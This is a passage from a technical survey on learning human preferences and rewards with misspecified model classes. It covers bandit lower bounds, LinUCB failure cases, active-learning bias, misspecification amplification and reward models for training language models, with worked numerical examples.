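With 1,001 features, this takes about 7,800 queries and guarantees a shortfall of at most about 92ε. If ε is 0.01 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.92, so the learner could name almost any option and still satisfy it. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.001. The guarantee is also poor in small problems. For four patient features and a constant, with the ε of 0.2 from the dependents example, it allows a shortfall of about 1.7, equivalent to 17 years on the waiting list.

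The typical error should be much smaller than the bound, which covers the worst case, where the deviations all push the prediction in the same direction. If their signs were independent and random, and the design spread its queries evenly over the 7,800 options, most of the deviations would cancel, and the typical error in a predicted weighted sum would be about half of ε instead of 45 times ε. But the definition of ε doesn't guarantee random signs, and a threshold or an interaction between features produces deviations with a clear pattern.

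The learner here does not adapt its questions, because it computes the design from the features before seeing any answers. Adaptive questioning did not help in the search for one good option, and it is unnecessary here. Researchers have begun to use designs computed in advance for language models. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) applies the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to decide which comparisons to send to annotators, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) chooses pairs by their expected effect on the language model trained on the answers. The 2024 paper's guarantee concerns the distance to a true set of weights, so it assumes realizability.

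Noise does not change the pattern. In *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues look for every option whose reward is within ε of the best. They guarantee a correct list if the misspecification level is smaller than the distance between the cutoff and the nearest option's reward, divided by 2√d, where d is the number of features. With 1,001 features and a nearest option 0.1 from the cutoff, the guarantee requires a level below 0.0016. They also show that once the permitted misspecification passes a certain finite size, the lower bound on queries is the same as if there were no features. They consider a learner that knows its class is wrong, but has no bound on how wrong, to be in the same position. The factor √d also appears in regret over time, and *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) collects several results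 showing that it is unavoidable there.

### Why a low average error is no protection

These results seem to conflict with everyday experience in machine learning, where slightly wrong models work well. The difference lies in how the learner is judged. Suppose it queries n options at random and its score is the average squared error on further options from the same distribution. Lattimore and colleagues note that under mild conditions, this error is of order

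d/n + ε².

The first term shrinks as the learner asks more questions, and the second has no factor of d. With 1,001 features, ε = 0.01 and ten million questions, each term is about 0.0001, and together they correspond to a typical error of about 0.014, ignoring constant factors.

The search for one good option among a million shows how both results can hold. A learner that predicts 0 for every option is wrong only about the good one, so its average squared error is 0.000001, but its predictions don't help find that option. A developer who tests a reward model on random held-out questions measures its average error, while someone who uses the model to select the single best response depends on its error at that response. Du and colleagues interpret their result similarly, saying that the learner lacks information about which distribution its predictions should be accurate on.

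### Whether the hard case is a fair one

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) objects to drawing general conclusions from the construction. Its features are drawn at random, without any knowledge of the reward, so they carry no information about it. They approximate the reward to within ε only because there are so many of them, and a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate any reward of this kind. A small ε therefore doesn't show that the features are related to what people want.

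Van Roy and Dong show that random features can achieve an error of ε for every possible position of the good option when ε√d is at least √(8 log k). If far fewer features achieve the same error, those features must depend on the reward and are therefore informative. Van Roy and Dong also prove that learning is efficient in that case. Their learner keeps every set of weights that agrees with the answers up to an allowance for ε, and queries the option on which these sets disagree most. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, it finds an option within one quarter of the best whenever ε√d is at most 1/100. They chose this limit for simplicity and could have set it higher.

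There is a wide range of ε between the two conditions where neither applies. For example, with 1,001 features, a million options and an accepted shortfall of one quarter, the design of Lattimore and colleagues is sufficient if ε is below about 0.0027. The lower bound is half a million queries in the worst case once ε exceeds about 0.083. Neither result covers a reward model that fits to within 0.01 or 0.05.

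Du and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argued that because almost any random features produce a hard case, the difficulty is not pathological and may arise in practice. Van Roy and Dong are more convincing about the main part of a reward, since nobody uses random features, and a patient's age or the activations of a trained language model do predict many choices. But features that predict most of a reward can still be uninformative about the rest. If the weighted sum ranks a large group of options about equally, and one of them is better for a reason unrelated to the features, the learner faces the original search within that group.

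Lattimore and colleagues calculate how exposed a particular set of features is. For a given number of queries, they choose the options to query so that a weighted sum of the features that is small on all of them can be only moderately large elsewhere. The ratio λ is the sum's largest possible size on any other option divided by its largest size on the queried ones. No learner with that many queries can guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ) on every option, and a simple one achieves ε(1 + 2λ). For two queries about the number of dependents, the best choice is zero and three, which gives a λ of 1. No method can then guarantee an error below 0.4, the error the straight line made.

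### When only a few features matter

The hard case also depends on weights that spread over all the features. The good option's vector typically has a small entry in each of the 1,001 positions. In *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, Dong and Yang (2023) study the case where a weighted sum of only s of the d features fits the reward to within ε. They call such a reward sparse. A reward with only one good option need not be sparse in this sense.

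Their learner lists every choice of s features, with a fine grid of possible weights for each. It looks for an option on which two remaining candidates disagree by more than 2.5ε, queries it, and eliminates at least one of the two. When no such disagreement is left, any remaining candidate is within 4ε of the truth on every option, so the error bound no longer has the factor √d. The number of queries is of order (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d, which grows only polynomially in d for a fixed s.

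Even with polynomial growth, the number of queries can be very large. With 1,001 features, two of which matter, and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 80 billion. A second algorithm, which replaces the grid with an optimal design for each choice of features, needs fewer than ten million queries in this case and guarantees an error of 9ε. Either limit is useful only if the number of options exceeds it. Dong and Yang also prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially in s if the error is to stay close to ε, so under sparsity the main difficulty is the number of features that matter rather than the number available.

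*Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2025) extends the result to sequences of H decisions, where the achievable shortfall is of order Hε. It also shows that estimating every option's reward with error below 2ε, with a success probability of 0.95, requires querying at least 90 percent of the options, even in the sparsest case of a single feature.

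An example with a single feature that equals ε for every option shows why. One option has a reward of either 2ε or −2ε, and the rest have 0. A weight of 1 fits all the rewards to within ε if the exceptional reward is 2ε, and a weight of −1 does so if it is −2ε. To estimate the exceptional reward with an error below 2ε, the learner must get its sign right, so it has to either find that option or guess the sign. A guess is right half the time, so a 95 percent chance of success requires a 90 percent chance of finding the option.

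### From rewards to comparisons

All these results count queries that return a reward, which people can rarely state. The papers on finding one good option do not cover comparisons, but a short argument extends the lower bound to them.

Suppose a learner could find the good option with n comparisons. Anyone who can query rewards could then simulate the comparisons. For each comparison of A and B, they would query r(A) and r(B) and sample an answer using the Bradley–Terry formula. If people answer by that formula, the learner succeeds as often with simulated answers as with real ones. The simulation uses at most 2n reward queries. Since finding the good option takes about k/2 reward queries, n must be at least about k/4. The same argument works for any feedback model in which the answer depends only on the two rewards and chance.

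When answers are random, no learner can be certain of the good option after finitely many comparisons, so the relevant lower bound is the one that allows some failure. Du and colleagues' bound of 0.9k reward queries, where k is the number of options, becomes 0.45k comparisons, or 450,000 for a million options.

Noise in the answers can greatly increase the number of questions needed. If the exception is worth 0.02, a person picks it over an ordinary option only 50.5 percent of the time. It then takes about 40,000 comparisons of that pair for the excess over 50 percent to reach two standard errors.

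A similar upper bound holds for comparisons if the features include a constant and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner repeatedly asks for a comparison between each option in the design and a fixed reference option, then estimates the difference in reward from the share of answers favoring each. If each difference is accurate to within β, the result of Lattimore and colleagues limits the error of every estimate to ε + (ε + β)√(2d). Reducing the standard error of one difference to 0.01 takes about 40,000 answers for an evenly matched pair, so the 7,800 options in the example with 1,001 features would need roughly 300 million answers.

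The search is long because an answer about one option reveals nothing about the exceptional one, not because the answers are comparisons. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves that, under realizability and Bradley–Terry answers, learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards for very general model classes, apart from a term that matters less as the rounds accumulate.

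### Exceptions in human values

In human values, the one good option corresponds to an exception that the features don't capture. Suppose a family wants a text to read at a funeral, and a language model could write a million different drafts. The reward model scores tone, length and religious content, and predicts the family's choices well. One draft contains a phrase that the dead woman used all her life. The family would choose that draft at once, but the features don't distinguish it from the others, so a learner that asks only about particular drafts can't find it without showing it to them.

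Many departures from a weighted sum are easier to find. In the dependents example, the person departs from the sum in the same way for every patient with the same number of dependents. A few queries about patients with zero, one and two dependents reveal the pattern, and adding one feature accounts for it. More generally, an exception made for a reason applies to every option that the reason covers. If it covers 1,000 options out of a million, random queries find the first one after about 1,000 tries on average.

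The form of the question matters as well. If the family could say which half of the list contained the best draft, then which quarter, and so on, 20 answers would identify it. They would have to read the drafts to answer those questions, but they might mention the phrase if someone asked what the text should contain. The lower bound does not cover either kind of question, because it counts only queries about the reward of individual options or pairs of them.

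The lower bound is also a worst-case result. It proves that some features and rewards make the search impractical, but Lattimore and colleagues point out that other features make it trivial. For example, if every feature is zero and ε is below one half, no two options' rewards can differ by as much as 1, so a learner with δ = 1 can name any option without asking a question. A small ε doesn't rule out valuable exceptions that no feature marks, and how often people's values contain them is an empirical question. With a million options and 4,097 random features, an exception worth 1 can exist even when ε is about 0.16. Adding more random features lowers ε further but doesn't make the exception easier to find.

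## Why adaptive learners can keep choosing a worse option, and when they do not

In the previous section, only the learner's final choice counted. A bandit algorithm is scored on every choice it makes along the way, so it soon stops picking options that look poor. If the model class is wrong, the best option may look poor every time the model is fitted, and the learner then stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

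### A trap with two options

Suppose a program sends someone a one-page or two-page report every day, and the person rates it. The one-page report is worth −1 to them and the two-page report −0.5, and the ratings vary a little around these values. The reward model has a single weight w and predicts a rating of w times the number of pages. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) considers this setting, with two options whose features are 1 and 2.

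The person dislikes both reports but dislikes the longer one less, and the model cannot represent this. Negative ratings produce a negative w, which makes two pages look worse than one. If a share p of the reports have one page, the least-squares fit is w = −1/(4 − 3p). This ranges from −0.25, when every report has two pages, to −1, when every report has one. The weight with the smallest worst-case error is −0.5, which gives an error of 0.5 on both reports, so ε is 0.5.

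Optimistic exploration does not help. LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, keeps a range of plausible weights and picks the option with the highest predicted rating under any of them. It sends two pages only while the range includes positive weights. The ratings of those reports pull the estimate toward −0.25 and narrow the range. Once the whole range is below zero, the program switches to one page. The new ratings pull the estimate toward −1, which implies a rating of −2 for the two-page report. The program never sends that report again and loses 0.5 per round, or almost 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. By then it correctly predicts the ratings of the reports it sends, so nothing in its data indicates a problem.

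Adding a constant to the model would fix this example, because two weights can match two ratings exactly. Using comparisons instead of ratings would also fix it, because the person would choose two pages over one more often than not, so the fitted w would be positive.

Neither remedy is enough with three lengths. Suppose reports of one, two and three pages are worth 0, 1 and 0.2. A reward linear in length is always highest for the shortest or the longest report, so no fit ranks two pages first. Saha and Gopalan's dueling algorithm would compare one page with three, the pair whose difference is most uncertain, until it was confident that three pages are better. It would then compare the three-page report with itself in every round, with a regret of 0.8 each time. The person would never see the two-page report, except possibly in random questions at the start.

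### Efficient learners leave options untried

A learner that saves questions by relying on features always runs some risk of missing a better option. Suppose there are 100,001 options with ten features each. One option is worth 0.5, the others are worth 0, and a weighted sum of the features gives these values exactly. Ignoring constants, an efficient linear learner keeps its regret to d√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000. Each wrong choice adds 0.5 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 20,000 wrong choices on average. This averages at most 0.2 tries for each of the 100,000 worse options, so at least one of them has a probability of 0.8 or more of never being tried.

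If that option's value is raised to 1, the learner's data stay the same until it tries the option, so the probability that it never does is still at least 0.8. A learner that never tries it loses at least 0.5 in every round, so the expected regret is at least 400,000. If the option to raise is chosen at random, the learner still misses it with probability at least 0.8, so the result does not depend on an adversary who picks the most neglected option.

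Trying every option once on the original problem would incur a regret of 50,000, five times the efficient learner's. If the rewards were noisy, the learner would have to try each option several times.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a general version. They take any algorithm whose regret on linear problems is at most of order d√T and give it a linear problem with c√T options that are all clearly worse than the best. The algorithm tries at least one of these options only about d/c times on average, however large T is. They then raise that option's value above all the others. This changes only the results of those few tries, so the algorithm still rarely tries the option, with some probability that does not shrink as T grows. In that case, it chooses the former best option in nearly every round, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

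However, that probability can be tiny. If the raised option succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, ten failures in a row become about 3.5 billion times less likely, so a learner that tried it ten times would almost certainly notice the difference. In practice, the theorem matters most when a learner has far more options than tries.

### Testing the model first

Ghosh and colleagues propose testing for linearity before relying on it. Their algorithm tries d + 1 options equally often. It fits the d weights to all but one of them, predicts the value of the last, and compares this prediction with that option's measured average. If the two confidence intervals overlap, it uses LinUCB from then on. Otherwise it discards the features and treats the options as unrelated, which keeps regret to order √(kT) for k options instead of d√T.

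Ignoring the features makes the bound 100 times larger in the earlier example with a million options and ten features. It does not make the bound larger in the paper's test on Yahoo search data, where Ghosh and colleagues grouped 20,000 rated search results into 500 clusters with 50 features and treated each cluster as an option. Since √500 is about 22, which is less than 50, the bound without features is lower than the linear one even if the rewards are perfectly linear.

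The test also showed that the check depends on the number of tries. A linear model had an average error of 0.15 on ratings that averaged 1.13. With 70 tries per option, or 3,570 rounds, the algorithm detected the misfit and dropped the features. With ten tries per option, the intervals were too wide to reveal the misfit, so the algorithm kept the linear model and had high regret.

The check examines 51 of the 500 options, so it would miss a single deviating option about 90 percent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to misfit that shows up in almost every set of d + 1 options, which excludes the single raised option in their own theorem.

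### A loss in every round

Lattimore and colleagues limit the damage for any misfit of size ε. Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it uses an experimental design, as in the previous section, to estimate the options still under consideration, and drops every option whose estimate is too far below the leader's. It then doubles the number of tries and starts again. This gives the regret bound introduced earlier. In full, for T rounds and k options, it is a constant times

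√(dT log(kT)) + εT√d log T.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per round. The part without ε becomes √(d log(kT)/T), which falls toward zero as T grows. Because the part with ε becomes ε√d log T, which never falls, the bound allows a permanent loss of about that size per round.

The logarithm comes from the number of phases, which grows with log T. In each phase, the algorithm may drop the best remaining option and keep another that is worse by about ε√d. A learner that knows ε can avoid this by dropping options more cautiously. Lattimore and colleagues also show that when there are about as many options as rounds, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case bound by more than logarithmic factors.

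When ε is small, the permanent loss takes many rounds to become the larger part of the bound. With a million options, and ignoring constants and the factor log T, the two parts are equal after about 260,000 rounds if ε = 0.01 and about 2,100 rounds if ε = 0.1. Judging by these bounds, someone who answers a few hundred questions will therefore lose more to noise than to a misfit of either size.

### When the best option is far ahead

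The bound covers the most harmful misfit of size ε, but many misfits cause no lasting loss. If the best option leads by a wide enough margin, a small misfit cannot hide it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, define the gap Δ as the smallest amount by which any option that is not the best falls short of it, in any round. Their condition is

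2√d · ε · ι ≤ Δ, where ι = (24 + 18R) log((72 + 54R)LB√d/Δ) + √(8R² log(1/p)).

Here R measures the noise, L and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, and p is the accepted probability of failure. Under this condition, total regret is at most of order d²/Δ, however many rounds follow.

Their algorithm modifies LinUCB to fit the weights only to answers about options whose predictions were still uncertain. Ordinary LinUCB uses every answer, so the possible effect of the misfit on its weights keeps growing. The modified version uses only a limited number of answers, which limits this effect. In the rounds whose answers it does not use, its choice falls short of the best option by less than Δ. No option falls short by an amount between zero and Δ, so the choice must be the best one.

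This version must be given Δ in advance. Zhang and colleagues show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves a limit of the same order without being given Δ. They also adapt the search for one good option to show that efficient learning is impossible in the worst case once ε exceeds about Δ/√d.

The proven condition is very strict. With ten features, a gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, vectors of length at most 1, R = 0.5 and a 5 percent probability of failure, ι is about 270 and ε must be below about 0.00006. Large sets of options also rarely contain one that scores clearly above the rest. If a million drafts are scored between 0 and 1, neighboring scores are about a millionth apart on average.

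### When errors shrink near the best option

A learner can tolerate large errors about poor options if it judges good ones accurately. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, formalize this by limiting the error at each option x to a fraction ρ of that option's shortfall. Some member r of the class must satisfy

|r(x) − r*(x)| ≤ ρ · (highest value of r* − r*(x)), with ρ below 1.

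The error at the best option is then zero, and no worse option can score higher in the model. For example, suppose reports of one, two, three and four pages are worth 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A straight line through 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 is exact for four pages. It is off by 0.45 for one page, half of that report's shortfall, and by at most half the shortfall for the others, so ρ is 0.5.

If ρ is small enough, unmodified LinUCB keeps its regret to order √T. The regret in any round is at most the chosen option's shortfall according to r plus ρ times the regret itself, so it is at most that shortfall divided by 1 − ρ. The misfit therefore multiplies the bound on regret by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed loss to every round.

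The proof requires

ρ < 1 / (8d √log(1 + TL²B²/(dR²))),

with R, L and B as before. For the reports, with two weights, 10,000 rounds and the other quantities equal to 1, the limit is 0.021, far below 0.5. Liu and colleagues call the restriction technical and conjecture that some algorithm can succeed with any ρ below 1. They point out that 1/√log T is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but with ten features the factor 8d brings this down to 0.0024.

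Later papers replace LinUCB with phased elimination, the method of Lattimore and colleagues. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) requires ρ to be at most 1/(64√d). This limit is about 0.005 for ten features and does not shrink as the number of rounds grows. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* gives a regret of order (1 + ρ)√(dT log(kT)), so the average loss per round falls toward zero.

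### When every fit picks the right option

Even errors much larger than the gap in value between two options can be harmless. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, consider two options with features 3 and 1 that are worth 20 and 18. With a single weight, the smallest possible worst-case error is 8.5, more than four times the gap. But fitting only the better option gives a weight of 6.7, fitting only the other gives 18, and fitting any mixture of data gives a weight in between. All these weights are positive, so every fit ranks the better option first.

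When each option has d features, any d options with linearly independent features determine a set of weights that matches their true values exactly. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that if all these exact solutions rank the true best option first, then without noise the least-squares fit does too, under any query distribution, because every such fit is a weighted average of the exact solutions.

The same calculation explains the two-option trap. The two-page report is better in every row of this table.

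| Value of one page | Value of two pages | w from one page only | w from two pages only | Report the model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | Always one page |
| −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | Depends on the ratings collected |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Always two pages |

When the values are −1 and 0.5, a program that has mostly sent one-page reports fits a negative weight and keeps sending them. Ghosh and colleagues prove that LinUCB can get stuck in a case like this if it picks the worse option almost every time at the start.

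The person who values the four lengths at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 meets Banerjee and Gopalan's condition. A line through any two of these values rises with length, so every fit ranks four pages first. Zhang and Liu's guarantees do not cover this person, because ε and the gap are both 0.1 and ρ is 0.5.

If the condition holds with some margin, LinUCB's regret is of order d√T. A simpler learner, which picks at random with probability 1/√t in round t and otherwise picks the option it currently estimates to be best, also keeps regret to order √T. Neither algorithm needs to know ε.

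The condition is more useful for explaining success than for predicting it, since checking it requires the true values of the options. It is also hard to satisfy when there are many options, because a single misleading set violates it. With 1,000 options and 20 features, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets to consider. However, a violation means only that some distribution of queries would mislead the learner, and the learner may never ask questions in those proportions.

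### Why many guarantees need ε in advance

Learners that use margins for uncertainty need to make them wide enough to cover both noise and misfit. They can measure noise by repeating a question. They cannot put an upper limit on the misfit, ε, from the answers collected so far, because ε is the model's largest error on any option, and that option may be one they have never tried. A learner may discard the best option if its margin is too narrow, and will keep trying poor options for longer than necessary if the margin is too wide.

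In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020), Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues calculate how wide the margin should be when the available options change from round to round. After t rounds, they add ε√t to the radius of LinUCB's set of plausible weights. This keeps the permanent loss to about ε√d per round, but it requires knowing ε. Lattimore and colleagues proposed a similar correction with the same requirement, and asked whether an algorithm could work without knowing ε. Zhang and colleagues credit Takemura and colleagues with showing in 2021 that SupLinUCB can.

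A learner can therefore keep its regret within a bound that depends on ε without knowing ε. But it cannot calculate that bound, so it cannot tell how good its choices are or when it has asked enough questions. This matters for the algorithm of Li and colleagues, which must correctly list all near-best options and then stop. They assume a fixed set of options, numerical rewards with light-tailed noise, and a misfit within the limit described in the previous section.

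Within that limit, the number of queries in the guarantee grows roughly as 1/(g − 2ε√d)², where g is the distance from the cutoff to the nearest option's reward. With d = 25 features and g = 0.1, an ε of 0.005 quadruples the number of queries compared with a correct model, and an ε of 0.009 multiplies it by 100. If ε is known, the learner can add ε√d to its margin, and the analysis shows that it then needs no more rounds than with a correct model.

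### The objective used to train language models

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training maximizes

average reward − (1/η) · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities for each response, π gives the trained model's, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best solution makes each response's probability proportional to π₀ · e^(ηr), where r is its reward. Responses with high rewards become more common, but the model does not always produce the best one.

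Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, analyze a learner that fits the reward, adds a margin that includes ε, and chooses responses using this formula. They measure regret against the best solution for the penalized objective. For a class of M reward functions with effective dimension D, their bound is of order

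η · (D log(MT) + Tε²).

The permanent loss per round is then about ηε², so halving ε cuts it to a quarter. For example, suppose two responses are equally good and the original model produces each half the time. The learned reward is 0.1 too high for one and 0.1 too low for the other. With η = 1, the trained model produces the overrated response 55 percent of the time, and the objective falls by only 0.005.

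The ε² term in the bound has no factor of the dimension d, which is hard to reconcile with earlier results. As η grows, the objective approaches choosing the best option, and in that setting a loss of about ε√d can be unavoidable. Hong and colleagues add ε to the margin only once, while Zanette and colleagues let its contribution grow with √t. Allowing the same growth here would give a loss of about ηDε² per round, which still falls with the square of ε but can be much larger.

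Low regret on this objective also does not mean the learner has found the best response. Suppose one funeral text in a million is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the original model produces all of them equally often, and η is 5. The best solution to this objective produces the good text only about once in 6,700 attempts, so a learner that never finds it loses about 0.00003 per round.

Hong and colleagues assume a numerical reward after each response, light-tailed noise, a finite class and a known ε. If ε is unknown, they suggest running copies of the algorithm with different candidate values and using a second algorithm to choose among the copies, which adds to the regret. Their bound does not cover learning from comparisons, which they leave to future work.

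## How the choice of questions enlarges the model's error

The bandit learners in the previous section lost reward because they stopped trying options that looked poor. A learner that only has to predict what people value has no such reason to avoid an option, but it can still choose questions that make the error from a wrong model class larger than necessary.

### Asking at the two ends

Suppose a person gives each patient a priority of x², where x is the patient's wait as a fraction of the longest wait on the list, so long waits count disproportionately. The learner assumes that priority follows a straight line, a + bx, and will use that line for patients whose values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This even spread is the target distribution, which describes how often each situation arises when the learned reward is in use.

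If the true priority were a line, it would be best to ask half the questions at x = 0 and half at x = 1, because widely separated points determine a line most precisely. With n answers whose noise has variance s², the noise adds 4s²/(3n) to the average squared error, compared with 2s²/n for evenly spread questions. Asking at the ends therefore takes a third fewer questions to reach the same error.

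The actual priorities at the ends are 0 and 1, so the fitted line is y = x. It overstates the priority of every patient in between, by as much as 0.25 for a patient halfway along, and its mean squared error is 1/30. Evenly spread questions lead to the line y = x − 1/6, whose mean squared error of 1/180 is the lowest any line can achieve on this target. Asking only at the ends therefore makes the error six times as large as necessary. Apart from noise, the answers at the ends fit y = x perfectly, so the learner has no evidence that the line is wrong in between.

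Asking at the ends can still be better when answers are few and noisy. The two kinds of error add up to 1/30 + 4s²/(3n) for questions at the ends and about 1/180 + 2s²/n for even questions, and these totals are equal when n = 24s². With s = 1, asking at the ends gives a smaller total error for fewer than 24 questions and a larger one for more than 24.

A learner that maximizes expected information gain makes the same choice. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a linear model with numerical answers, this learner picks the option whose prediction is most uncertain. That uncertainty depends on which questions the learner has asked but not on the answers, so it would ask the same questions whatever the person said.

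### When the bias appears

Sloman and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 questions each, in which the truth was a quadratic curve and the target distribution was uniform. When the model was quadratic, or cubic and so more flexible than necessary, choosing questions by information gain reduced the error faster than choosing them at random, but both methods ended at the same level. When the model was a straight line, which is too simple to fit the curve, choosing questions by information gain ended with a higher error than choosing them at random.

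They also measured how badly the model class fit in each experiment, using the average divergence between the truth and the best-fitting line. The bias was larger when the fit was worse. The questions did not depend on the answers, so a worse model could not have led to worse questions. Instead, the same unbalanced questions cause more bias when the line fits badly.

The bias disappeared when the learner assumed ten times as much noise as there was. The assumed noise could have done this by changing the questions, but the bias still almost vanished when Sloman and colleagues repeated the simulation with the original questions. These results make the remedy look stronger than it is, because they scored each model by the probability it gave to new answers. A model that assumes more noise makes vaguer predictions, which are penalized less when they are wrong. The assumed noise changes the fitted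 line only through the influence of the prior. It makes the learner less overconfident, but a decision that depends on which patient scores higher would mostly stay the same. Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated choices between gambles.

### How much the error can grow

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, give a general limit on this kind of damage and name it misspecification amplification. For each option, divide its share of the target distribution by its share of the queries, and let C be the largest of these ratios. If the class contains M reward functions, the mean squared error of ordinary least squares on the target is at most of order

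C · ε² + C · log(M/δ)/n,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The second term is due to noise and shrinks as the number of answers n grows. The first does not shrink, even though some member of the class has a mean squared error of at most ε² on every target.

An example with two reward functions shows that least squares can do this badly. Suppose one question in 100 is about a patient with a rare condition, and a hospital will use the learned reward only for patients with that condition, so C is 100. The first reward function is wrong by 0.05 for every patient. The second is wrong by 0.499 for patients with the condition and exactly right for everyone else. Their mean squared errors on the questions are 0.00250 and 0.00249, so with enough answers, least squares picks the second. For patients with the condition, its mean squared error is 0.249, almost 100 times that of the first.

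In the x² example, the error grows only sixfold, even though the bound gives no limit on it. C is infinite there because the learner asks only at the ends and never about anyone in between, but a straight line fixed at two points has little room to go wrong between them. C measures what can happen with an arbitrary class of reward functions. With a class as flexible as a large neural network, it is easier to imagine a reward function that is accurate on common questions and badly wrong on rare ones.

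### Comparing rewards only where they disagree

In the hospital example, the second reward function won because of many tiny advantages on patients for whom both functions were nearly right. Disagreement-based regression, a method from Amortila and colleagues, removes these advantages from the comparison. For every pair of reward functions f and g, it considers only the options on which their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ, and subtracts g's squared error on those options from f's. The score of f is the largest of these differences over all g, and the method picks the function with the lowest score.

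With ε = 0.05 and τ = 3ε = 0.15, the two functions in the example differ by less than τ for ordinary patients, so the method ignores answers about those patients when comparing the functions. The functions differ by much more for patients with the rare condition. The first function is far more accurate for these patients, so the method chooses it.

The proof uses a reward function r̄ that is within ε of the truth everywhere. If another function f differs from r̄ by at least 2ε on some option, then f is wrong by at least ε there, so it cannot be more accurate than r̄. Therefore, on the options that count toward the comparison, no other function can appear more accurate than r̄ by more than the noise. With τ = 3ε, the mean squared error on any target is at most 17ε² plus the noise term. In the example, 17ε² is 0.0425, instead of 0.249.

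The learner does not need to know the target distribution, and an extension of the method also works without knowing ε. But the noise term contains C, so rare cases still need many answers. If a learner asks about a million options equally often and someone then uses its reward to pick one, C is a million, and the noise term is small only after more than a million answers. The result is therefore consistent with the lower bounds on finding one good option. Amortila and colleagues say that the method does not appear to be computable for classes of realistic size, and their analysis assumes numerical answers to questions drawn from a fixed distribution.

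### Three sources of error

Tang and colleagues divide the error into parts to find out what a good set of questions should do. Let r* be the true reward, r̄ the best-in-class reward on the target distribution, and r̂ the fitted reward. With averages taken over the target, the mean squared error of r̂ is

average (r̄ − r*)² + average (r̂ − r̄)² + 2 · average (r̄ − r*)(r̂ − r̄).

The model's error has three parts. The first is the error that remains even with the best reward the model class can represent. The second is how far the choice of questions moved the fitted reward away from that best one. The third is positive when the first two errors point in the same direction and negative when they offset each other. Tang and colleagues call these cases amplification and de-amplification.

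For the line through the ends, the first part is 1/180. The second is 1/36, because the fitted line is 1/6 above the best line everywhere. The third is zero, as it always is for linear models fitted by least squares, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with every other line. The total is 1/30.

The third part can be negative in other classes. Suppose a class contains only two values for some kind of patient, one 0.3 too high and the other 0.31 too low. The high one is best in class. If the learner chooses the low one, the three parts are 0.09, 0.372 and −0.366, for a total of 0.096. The fit is far from the best-in-class reward but almost as accurate. The third part can at most cancel the second, because no member of the class has a smaller error than the best one.

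Tang and colleagues also derive a version of the bound by Amortila and colleagues that contains the average of (r̂ − r̄)(r̄ − r*) over the queries. The bound is lower when this average is positive, so they argue for questions on which the product is positive. However, the average can be positive only while noise still affects the fit. With unlimited answers from a fixed query distribution, least squares fits the queries at least as well as r̄ does, and expanding the squares shows that the average must then be zero or negative. For the line through the ends, it is −1/36.

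### The R-IDeA rule

Their selection rule, R-IDeA, gives each possible question a score that is the product of three factors. The first is its expected information gain. The second is

1 − λ · (distance to the target with this question) / (distance to the target without it),

where the distance measures how different the questions asked so far are from a sample of the target distribution. A question scores higher if it makes the whole set more representative, and λ controls how much this matters. The third factor favors questions on which the current fit disagrees with a second model by more than a threshold τ. The learner trains this second model to fit the same answers while staying different from the first, as a stand-in for the unknown r̄.

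The justification for the third factor has a gap. Tang and colleagues argue that the product (r̂ − r̄)(r̄ − r*) must be positive on any option where r̂ and r̄ are far enough apart, but the size of a difference does not determine its sign. If the true reward is 0, the best-in-class reward is 0.1 and the fitted reward is −1, the difference is large and the product is −0.11. The factor may still help, because a question on which two plausible fits disagree is a good way to tell them apart.

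They tested the rule on three problems with numerical answers. In the first, the truth is 1 + 2x − 0.5x², the model is a straight line, and the target is uniform between −4 and 4. They ran it 20 times with ten questions each. This curve is a stretched version of the x² example, so asking only at the ends would again multiply the lowest possible error by six, from 5.7 to 34.1. Information gain alone did worse than random questions, information gain with the representativeness factor did better than both, and the full rule did best. The third part of the error is zero for this model, so the improvement must have come from a fit closer to the best line.

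The other two problems were locating two sound sources from 30 measurements and choosing when to take ten blood samples in the 24 hours after a drug dose. In the main comparisons, R-IDeA again had the lowest error, although its questions resembled the target less than those of any other method, so similarity to the target is not the only thing that affects error.

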